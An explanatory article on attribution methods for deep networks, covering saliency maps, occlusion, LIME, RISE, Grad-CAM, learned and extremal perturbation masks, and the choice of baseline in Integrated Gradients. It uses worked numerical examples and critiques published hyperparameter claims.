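# Practical choices and pitfalls in explaining deep networks

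## What goes into an explanation of a network's output

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic, often many millions of them, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. The owner of an image classifier can therefore inspect every multiplication behind the label "greyhound" and still not know whether the label depended on the dog's head or the sofa behind it. Since the early 2010s, researchers have published dozens of methods that try to answer such questions for one output at a time.

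Most of these methods produce an attribution map, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one output of the network. For images, software usually colours the scores and lays them over the photograph, and many authors call the result a saliency map or heat map. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for more or less the same thing.

### Six methods for images

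The simplest method uses the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the network's score for a class with respect to every pixel, which takes only one backward pass. The derivative measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. They kept its absolute value and, for colour images, used the largest absolute value across the colour channels.

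Gradient maps look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this happens because the derivative changes sharply between images that look the same to a person. They averaged the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Where the probability drops, the square covers something that the output depends on.

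*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random subsets of them, runs the network on each altered copy and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

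RISE also hides random parts of the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones and enlarge it smoothly to the size of the photograph. This gives a mask, an array of values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep. A pixel's score is the average class probability over thousands of such masks, each counted according to how visible it leaves that pixel. (Other methods learn one good mask by optimisation instead of drawing many at random.)

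*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains an image classifier's output using the network's last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern and roughly preserves its position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. For the VGG network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches over the photograph.

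### What the user has to choose

Each of these recipes has hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody had to pick. The table gives the values from the original papers, except for LIME's sample count, which Petsiuk and colleagues took from LIME's code. A logit is the network's score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

| Method | Output explained | Unit scored | What replaces a removed part | Budget | Display |
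|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | logit | pixel | nothing removed | one backward pass for each of 10 crops | absolute value |
| SmoothGrad | logit | pixel | nothing removed, noise added | about 50 noisy copies | absolute value, extremes capped |
| Occlusion | probability | square patch | grey | one run per position | probability at each position |
| LIME | probability | superpixel | grey | 1,000 samples | ten superpixels, the rest greyed out |
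| RISE | probability | pixel, by way of a 7 × 7 grid | zero intensity | 4,000 or 8,000 masks | heat map |
| Grad-CAM | logit | cell of a 14 × 14 grid | nothing removed | one forward and a partial backward pass | negative values dropped, map enlarged |

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 published methods using three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. They combined the options in new ways to build more than 60 new methods, which suggests that many published methods are slight variations on one procedure. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use five choices to cover a wider family of methods and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

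The unit sets an explanation's resolution, the size of the smallest region that can get its own score. It also limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The cause is the tint of the whole image, which no selection of superpixels can represent. For text, the unit is usually a word or a token, the piece of a word that a language model handles as one item.

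An image classifier cannot run on a photograph with a hole in it, so removing a part means filling the gap with something else. The value or input that stands for "feature absent" is called the baseline. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, needs a baseline too. Every candidate has side effects. A blur leaves large, soft shapes such as mountains in place, as Covert and colleagues observe. A grey square produces an image unlike the training data, known as an out-of-distribution input, and the network's output on it may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

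Even the word "zero" is ambiguous. Covert and colleagues list occlusion under "zeros", while Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square. Both can be right, because Zeiler and Fergus's network subtracts the average training image from each input, so a zero after that step corresponds to a dull average colour in the photograph. Without the subtraction, a zero would be black.

The number of network runs used to explain an output can differ by a factor of thousands. Petsiuk and colleagues ran occlusion with a 64-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, that takes 441 runs if the square stays inside the frame. Their own method used up to 8,000 runs and still gave noisy maps for some images, especially those with objects of different sizes. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples, but they judged this by eye.

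The way an explanation is displayed can change what the reader believes, though neither Covert and colleagues nor Sarpong and Commey count display among their basic choices. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have such large gradients that an uncapped map may come out almost entirely black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. Taking absolute values makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it. Some methods multiply the map by the image, which makes it sharper, though part of the sharpness may come from edges in the image itself. Multiplying also means that if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the output depends on it.

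### Logit or probability

Even the choice of output can change which objects a map highlights. A classifier converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum over all classes. The probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of "dog" also depends on the logits of every other class.

Take an invented photograph of a dog on a leash beside a tennis ball, and a network with three classes. Its logits are 2 for "dog", 1 for "tennis ball" and 0 for "cat". Suppose that the dog's face adds 1 to the "dog" logit, that the leash has no effect on "dog" but takes 2 off "cat", and that the ball adds 2 to "tennis ball". Covering one region at a time gives these results:

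| Region covered | Logits (dog, ball, cat) | Probability of "dog" | Change in "dog" logit | Change in "dog" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | | |
| face | 1, 1, 0 | 0.422 | −1 | −0.243 |
| leash | 2, 1, 2 | 0.422 | 0 | −0.243 |
| ball | 2, −1, 0 | 0.844 | 0 | +0.179 |

Only the face matters when the logit for "dog" is the output being explained. When it is the probability, the leash matters exactly as much as the face, because covering the leash raises the score for "cat" while leaving the score for "dog" unchanged. The ball then counts as evidence against "dog", but a map of absolute values would show it about three quarters as bright as the face.

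Gradients behave in the same way. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of a class probability p_c with respect to an input x, where z_i is the logit of class i:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i p_i ∂z_i/∂x)

For the uncovered photograph, the gradient of the "dog" probability is 0.223 times the gradient of the "dog" logit, minus 0.163 times that of "tennis ball", minus 0.060 times that of "cat". The subtracted weights of the other classes always add up to the weight of the class being explained. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a matching theorem for Grad-CAM. Before the step that drops negative values, a map of one probability is a combination of the logit maps of all the classes, so a network with a thousand classes combines a thousand maps.

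Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability when generating images that maximise a class, because an optimiser could raise the probability just by lowering the logits of other classes. They also used the logit for their attribution maps.

Logits can also mislead, however, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical probabilities and very different logit gradients. A pixel that raises all three logits equally does not affect the probabilities, but it scores highly on a logit map. Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities in general, and logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients tend to vanish when the network is almost certain.

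The right output to explain depends on the question. Someone who asks why the answer was "dog" rather than "tennis ball" needs an explanation that includes the competing classes. When Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face but left the ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball". A map of the Pomeranian probability alone shows that the probability dropped, but not which logit changed. A map can also mislead readers who do not know which output it explains, and the method's name does not always identify that output. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM on the logit, but Lerma and Lucas found code under the same name that uses the probability.

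### Judging a map without an answer key

Checking whether a map is right requires already knowing how the network arrived at its output, which is what the map is meant to show. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is true to the model or supply correct examples to train on. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth, so they looked through 200 random images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object. They also conceded that the speckle in gradient maps might be accurate, since a network could depend on scattered pixels.

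*Saliency Maps* shows that different methods can highlight different parts of the same image. In a photograph of a greyhound and a book, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps highlight the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. For a bowl of ramen, SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the surroundings of the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network might use any of these to recognise soup. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

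A convincing map is weak evidence of how a network produced its output. People find a map convincing when it highlights the object in the photograph, and a procedure that found the object without using the network would convince them just as much. Researchers therefore compare the map with a random control, which is a deliberately uninformed version of the method or the network, and apply sanity checks, which are tests that any valid explanation should pass.

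Researchers can also create a ground truth for testing attribution maps. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) retrain a classifier on altered images until a known trigger pattern controls its prediction, then check whether the maps find the trigger. To compare methods fairly, they first had to decide which output to explain and how to post-process the maps, because both choices changed the result. A planted trigger is also probably a much simpler cause than those behind most ordinary predictions.

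Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating different qualities of an explanation as one. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the network computes. Plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg use the word, is how convincing people find the explanation. Localisation is how much of a map falls on the labelled object, which researchers can measure using annotators' bounding boxes.

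Petsiuk and colleagues use a car on a road to show that a faithful map can localise an object poorly. If the classifier labels the image "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map highlights the road and gets a lower localisation score. Localisation is an even worse test when the classifier is wrong. The classifier in *Saliency Maps* labelled an octopus as an eel with 70% confidence, so there is no eel in the photograph to draw a box around.

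A plausible explanation can be similarly misleading, even when it helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust its outputs when the explanations looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a courtroom, where a judge may mistake the highlighted reasons for the real ones.

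An explanation can still be both plausible and faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) studies explanations that language models write of their own answers, and reports a positive correlation between a measure of their faithfulness and their plausibility as rated by the language model GPT-4o. It warns that the sample was small. Even with a larger sample, a correlation across models would be weak evidence about any single explanation.

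Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. They also argue that researchers should measure it without relying on human judgement. Researchers commonly test the attribution map on the network itself instead, for example by deleting pixels in order of their scores and tracking the output. This again requires choosing a baseline, in this case the value that replaces the deleted pixels.

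The image methods described here date from 2013 to 2018. Much current work concerns language models, where researchers face the same kinds of choice. Some look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. They test it by ablation, replacing an internal activation with another value to remove its information, and they have to choose that value, just as Zeiler and Fergus chose grey. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The units they score therefore depend on how the autoencoder was trained, including its hyperparameters.

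## Finding the important region with a learned mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) search for a single good mask in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, whereas RISE averages over thousands of random ones. The aim of their "deletion game" is to find the smallest part of the photograph whose removal makes the class score drop sharply.

The mask m holds a value m(u) for each pixel u, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. Write x for the photograph, Φ(x; m) for the photograph after masking, and f_c for the network's probability for class c. The basic objective is to choose the m that minimises

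λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

The first term adds λ for each removed pixel. The second is small once the network gives the class a low score. Gradient descent starts from some mask and repeatedly changes its values to lower the total.

Fong and Vedaldi also define a "preservation game", where the aim is to keep as little of the photograph as possible while the score stays high. The two games can select different regions. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", the mask has to remove both in the deletion game but only has to keep one in the preservation game.

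### Masks that fool the network

In practice, the basic objective tends to produce masks that don't show where the evidence for the class was. Fong and Vedaldi show a photograph of a cup for which the learned mask adds intricate swirls along the rim. In a photograph of a pole against the sky, the mask leaves the pole unchanged and puts sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks score well on the objective because the network no longer recognises either image correctly.

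This can happen because a mask can create a pattern as well as hide parts of the image. Suppose that removed pixels fade to grey. The mask can then set each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image to any shade between its original colour and grey. This is enough to add a faint pattern across the whole photograph, and faint patterns can easily fool neural networks. Researchers call images with such patterns adversarial examples. The penalty on removal gives little protection, since it is the same for fading every pixel by 2% as for completely removing one patch of about 32 by 32 pixels.

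Fong and Vedaldi accept that these artefacts are part of how the network behaves, but they want to describe its behaviour under normal conditions, where such images would almost never occur.

### The remedies of 2017

Their solution combines several changes. Some are forms of mask regularisation, penalties or constraints that keep a learned mask small, smooth or close to binary. Others change the baseline or the starting point of the search.

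For the baseline, they use a copy of the photograph blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. They also tried an average colour and random noise, but both allow sharp colour contrasts, which make artefacts easier to create. A blurred pixel takes its colour from its surroundings, so the mask can introduce less contrast. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) instead uses a zero image because it gives the "most pleasing visual explanations".

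Gradient descent adjusts a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold to the size of the photograph and then blurs slightly. This cuts the number of adjustable values from 50,176 to 784 and prevents the mask from forming pixel-sized patterns. It also limits the resolution of the explanation, because each value controls a patch about 8 pixels wide.

A total-variation penalty discourages differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi raise each difference to the power β = 3, which penalises sharp edges more than gradual ones. A single jump from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the penalty, while four equal steps add only 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. With β = 1, both would add the same amount. The penalty therefore removes isolated specks, but it also favours soft, rounded blobs.

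Random jitter shifts the mask relative to the photograph by 0 to 3 pixels during the search. A pattern that fools the network only when it lines up exactly with particular pixels stops working after a shift, so gradient descent is less likely to produce one.

Finally, Fong and Vedaldi start the search from the smallest centred circle whose blurring achieves 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole photograph would cause. They do not explain this choice, but it probably helps because gradient descent only makes local improvements. From this circle, it can trim a deletion that already works instead of having to find one from an intact photograph. By centring the circle, they also assume that the object is near the middle.

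The full objective is

λ₁ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x shifted by τ; M))]

Here M is the enlarged and blurred mask, ∇m(u) is the change in the mask around u, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ. The published settings for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, with 300 steps of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1. The blur applied to the enlarged mask has a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

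These weights have a large effect on the result. If the sums run over the 28 by 28 grid, removing the entire photograph adds a penalty of only 0.078, while the class probability can fall by as much as 1. One sharp straight edge across the grid adds 0.28. The published settings therefore penalize sharp edges much more than large areas. They are also meant for outputs that are probabilities, so someone who switched to logits, which can run into the tens, would have to choose the weights again.

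The smoothness penalty is not enough by itself. Fong and Vedaldi list the same values of λ₁, λ₂ and β for the failed mask with the pole as for their final settings. The reported differences are that the failed mask used a constant colour instead of blur and targeted the top five classes instead of one. They do not test the remedies one at a time in the main text, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

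A test by Fong and Vedaldi gives better evidence that the whole combination works. They blurred their finished masks further, turned them into plain on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The class score fell quickly with all three baselines, even though the search had used only blur. A mask that relied on a delicate pattern would probably have stopped working after these changes.

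They also found that, on average, boxes drawn around their masks were the smallest needed to suppress the class by a given amount. This result is less impressive because the search had minimised nearly the same quantity.

Some masks led to findings that could be checked. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. For a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Learned masks did poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the area and smoothness penalties.

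### How later papers describe the method

Covert and colleagues write that the optimisation tricks are "key to providing visually compelling explanations", but omit them from their formal account. That account keeps only the goal of lowering the class probability while blurring a small part of the image, which is close to the basic objective that fails. Sarpong and Commey include the total-variation penalty in their formula but not the enlargement or the jitter. Some simplification is unavoidable when comparing many methods, as both works aim to do, but a reader who implemented either formula would miss much of what makes the method work.

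*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls the method highly sensitive to some of its hyperparameters. The paper's modified version starts from random mask values and stops when the class probability reaches chance level.

A smooth mask might look better without being a better explanation. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) addresses this by measuring two properties. Completeness is roughly whether the kept pixels are enough to recover the network's answer. Soundness is roughly whether masks fail to support answers the network did not give equally well. Total variation and enlargement lowered completeness but significantly improved soundness. This makes sense if an unrestricted mask can create evidence for almost any class, and it gives a reason other than appearance to use smooth masks.

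### Fixing the area

Even with the artefacts under control, the 2017 objective adds together a class score, an area and a measure of roughness, which are all in different units. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that nobody can say what a particular trade-off between them means. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks. If one mask is slightly larger than another and leaves a slightly higher score, neither is better until someone decides how much a difference in area should count against a difference in score.

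Their alternative fixes the area in advance. The user asks for the mask that keeps, say, 10% of the photograph and gives the highest class score. Of two smooth masks with the same area, the one with the higher score is better. The method normally uses the preservation game and explains the logit, whereas the 2017 version normally used the deletion game and explained the probability.

Enforcing the area is hard because gradient descent needs mask values between 0 and 1, but the final mask should be close to binary. Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with an ideal list. For a target area a, the ideal list has zeros for the first fraction 1 − a of the pixels and ones for the rest. The sorting loss is the sum of squared differences between the two lists.

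Take a mask with four pixels, (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4), and a target area of 0.5:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Ideal list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The average of this mask is already 0.5, so a penalty on average area would not change it. The sorting loss pushes the two lower values towards 0 and the two higher values towards 1. This controls the area and makes the mask nearly binary, without specifying which pixels to keep.

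Smoothness comes from the way the method builds the mask. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which flattens small peaks. Max-convolution multiplies the neighbours by the same weights but takes the largest product. The difference shows up with a single spike and the kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5), which ordinary smoothing first divides by its sum of 2:

| | Values |
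|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Normalised convolution | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| Max-convolution | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 |

Ordinary smoothing lowers the mask's peak to 0.5, so a small region could never satisfy the sorting loss. Max-convolution keeps the peak at 1. Fong and colleagues prove that the smoothed mask can never change more steeply than the kernel. This guarantees a level of smoothness, whereas a total variation penalty only discourages abrupt changes.

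A true maximum sends gradients to only one neighbour at a time, so the method uses a softened maximum with a temperature T. At the method's setting of 1/T ≈ 20, the peak in this example stays almost exactly at 1. At 1/T = 3, with averaging over all five positions, the peak would drop to 0.83.

The user can now repeat the search for several areas. Fong and colleagues use 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, and select the smallest mask that scores at least as high as the untouched photograph. They call this mask an extremal perturbation. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. On 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the selected size.

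Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask produces an equally large response, so one mask describes a whole family of alternatives. This is true of the mathematical definition, but the computed masks support a weaker claim, because gradient descent may miss the best mask of a given area and only some areas are tested. If a mask covering 20% of the image passes and one covering 10% fails, one covering 12% might have passed too. The conclusion also covers only smooth masks, since unrestricted masks can produce artefacts like those seen in 2017.

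### Which hyperparameters are left

The abstract of Fong and colleagues' 2019 paper describes innovations that "allow us to remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) repeats this claim and notes that the masks are extremely smooth. The version of the abstract on the conference website is narrower and refers to "all tunable weighing factors".

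The table tests the broader wording by comparing the paper with the defaults in the paper's own code, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*.

| Setting | 2019 paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Area kept | six values, 5% to 80% | 10% |
| Steps of gradient descent | 1,600 | 800 |
| Strongest blur | no value in the list of settings | standard deviation of 20 pixels |
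| Spacing of the mask grid | coarser than the image | 7 pixels |
| Smoothing kernel | flat centre, then decay | a different curve, size 21 pixels |
| Weight on the sorting loss | 300, doubled twice | 300, raised by 0.35% at every step |
| Form of the sorting loss | sum over pixels | mean over pixels |
| Random change to the image | none listed | mirror image at every second step |
| Threshold for choosing an area | score of the untouched photograph | none, returns a mask for each area |

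The method depends on several settings, even though it is described as having no tunable hyperparameters. Blur strength, kernel size and grid spacing all affect which masks are possible and what input the network receives. The threshold determines which mask counts as the explanation.

The method also still needs a weight λ on the sorting loss. Fong and colleagues argue that its value hardly matters as long as it is very large, because the mask will then meet the area constraint almost exactly. This is reasonable, but the values they use vary a lot. The weight ends at 1,200 in the paper and at about 4,900 in the code. Taken literally, the paper's formula also sums the loss over pixels, while the code averages it, which makes the same weight more than 50,000 times weaker on a 224×224 image. The penalty in the code is still strong at the start. With a target area of 10% and a mask that keeps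 everything, it is about 270, compared with logits in the tens. For the 528 channels of a layer in GoogLeNet, Fong and colleagues use a third schedule, in which the weight increases from 0 to 1,500.

It is therefore more accurate to say only that the 2019 method removes the need to balance area and smoothness against the class score. That is still an improvement, and an area given as a percentage of the photograph is much easier to understand than λ₁ = 0.0001.

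It is less clear how much better the resulting masks are. In their supplement, Fong and colleagues compare old and new masks on 60 photographs. The old masks always form one connected region, sometimes miss the object and sometimes look speckled. The new ones can pick out several objects of the same class. But the old masks explain GoogLeNet and the new ones explain VGG16, so some of the differences may come from the networks. Judging by eye, Fong and colleagues also report that the new masks change when the network's weights are randomised.

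The papers also contain errors and inconsistencies that can trip up anyone reimplementing these methods. In the 2017 paper, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel under the formulas for constant colour and noise but blurs it most strongly under the formula for blur. The kernel in the 2019 paper lacks a minus sign, so it grows with distance although the text says it decays. The supplement starts the search from mask values of one half, while the paper and the code start from 1.

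### Contours and coordinate networks

Recent methods regularise more through the mask's shape. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) trains a small neural network to produce the mask for one photograph. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and the desired area, and returns the mask value at that point. A filter like the one from 2019 then smooths the mask. Training takes about three minutes per photograph.

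The main benefit is that a single network covers a range of areas. The 2019 method starts again for each area, so the 5% mask and the 10% mask may cover different parts of the object. Byra and Skibbe's masks grow steadily as the area increases, which makes them easier to read, but the steady growth comes partly from the small network. If the classifier's best 5% region lay outside its best 10% region, a method that favours gradual change could hide this.

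On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, an average of 68% of the new masks' area fell on the object, compared with 63% for extremal perturbations. On PASCAL VOC, the figures were 44% and 46%, not a significant difference. These figures measure localisation, so they do not show that the new masks are more faithful.

More importantly, the explanation may not be unique. For some photographs, training the small network from different random starting weights produced plausible masks that did not overlap. Byra and Skibbe then searched for alternatives by penalising overlap with earlier masks. For a photograph of a boat, they found masks on different parts of the boat, on the water and on the sky. A single mask from any of these methods can show that a region is enough for the network's answer, but not that it is the only such region.

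*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the shape much further. Its mask is the inside of a closed curve around a movable centre. A short Fourier series (a sum of waves) sets the distance from the centre to the curve in each direction. With the default of five waves, the mask has 13 adjustable numbers, compared with 784 for the 2017 mask, and can't form swirls or specks.

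The mask must, however, be star-convex, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any point of the mask stays inside it. It cannot have a hole, so it cannot mark a ring without including the middle, and it represents deep indentations poorly. A penalty on the faster waves also favours round shapes, and Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles elongated objects poorly even with several contours. A neat outline around an object is therefore weak evidence that the network used a neat, compact region, because the method can hardly produce anything else.

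The method also changes what the mask explains, from a class score to an embedding, the list of numbers that the classifier computes before it assigns a label. The kept region should give an embedding similar to the original photograph's, and the rest of the photograph should not. This objective doesn't depend on a class, so a photograph of a dog and a ball would get the same explanation for both labels.

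Karimzadeh and colleagues say the method has only two major free choices, the starting centre and the weight on the wave penalty. Starting from nine centres led to the same object each time, which is reassuring. But their appendix also specifies the number of waves, limits on the radius, the blur, a schedule for sharpening the edge, a cap on the area weight and a learning rate.

The evidence that the contours are faithful is thin. On 100 ImageNet photographs and DINO, a network trained on images without labels, the main text reports a faithfulness score of 0.045 for contours and −0.052 for the 2019 method. The appendix gives −0.033 and 0.010 for what appears to be the same experiment, and all its 95% confidence intervals for DINO include zero. On ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, the 2019 method scored higher, at 0.091 against 0.050. For DINO, the contours put more of their area on the labelled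 object, at 81% compared with 76%, but a method that can only draw compact blobs has an advantage on compact objects.

The older remedies are also still in use. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses a total-variation penalty. It also places random backgrounds behind the kept region and requires the prediction to stay the same. Like the 2017 jitter, this makes it harder for a mask to succeed through one lucky arrangement of pixels, but it varies the baseline instead of the position.

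### The same problem in feature visualisation

Feature visualisation uses gradient descent to create an image that strongly activates one unit of a network, and it runs into similar artefacts. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that without restrictions, the result is mostly noise and fine, meaningless patterns. The usual remedies are a total variation penalty, blurring, and random shifts, rotations or changes of scale. A stronger option is to require the image to come from a generator trained on real photographs, but then it may be unclear which parts reflect the network and which the generator. Even a clear image can mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) fed such images back into the classifier Inception-V1 and compared the activations with those from real photographs. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for an image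 generated for one class differed about as much from those for photographs of that class as from those for photographs of other classes. They also altered networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

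## Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

A learned mask uses the baseline to fill in whatever it removes. Integrated Gradients uses the baseline as a starting point instead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x and average the gradient over the points along it. The score of feature i is

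IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output, and α rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is black, the points on the path are copies of the photograph at every brightness from 0% to 100%.

The averaging solves a problem with plain gradients called saturation. Once a network is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the input hardly affect the output, so the gradient can be close to zero even for features that the answer depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns no importance to x, even though x is the function's only input. On the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half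 and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so people can read them as shares of a total. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of a chemistry network's prediction, and all other pairs −3%. But completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't help anyone choose one.

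### One input, several complete answers

Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), using the first two baselines in the table. The third baseline shows that even the signs of the attributions can change.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |

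For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), the gradient with respect to each input equals the value of the other input. With a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together, so each gradient averages 0.5 and each input receives an attribution of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ stays constant, so its attribution is 0 and x₂ receives the full change of 1. With a baseline of (2, 2), the output falls from 4 to 1, and each input receives −1.5.

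Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores describe only the input. The baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both pass that check but give different scores.

### Why black pixels score zero

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline because a black image contains no objects. They say random noise would also work, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still describes a black baseline as standard practice.

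The difficulty comes from the factor (x_i − x′_i), which is zero for every black pixel when the baseline is black. These pixels therefore get zero attribution, as they do in maps that multiply the gradient by the image. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a killer whale whose black parts get no attribution, although the network labels the photograph correctly. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, show the same problem with black jets. A white baseline would instead give white pixels zero attribution.

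This is partly intended. An absent feature should get no credit, and the baseline defines what "absent" means. But black pixels can also be evidence. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar would get a score of 0 for a patient whose level is 0, even though that level would be fatal.

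### Other ways to represent absence

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a single colour:

| Baseline | Construction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | every pixel the same | pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | each colour value replaced by the farther end of its range | outlines of the object remain |
| Blur | a blurred copy of the photograph | pixels similar to their neighbours may score low |
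| Uniform noise | random colours | pixels that match by chance score near zero |
| Gaussian noise | the photograph plus random noise | as above, and the noise level is another setting |
| Training photographs | other images from the training data | slower to compute accurately |

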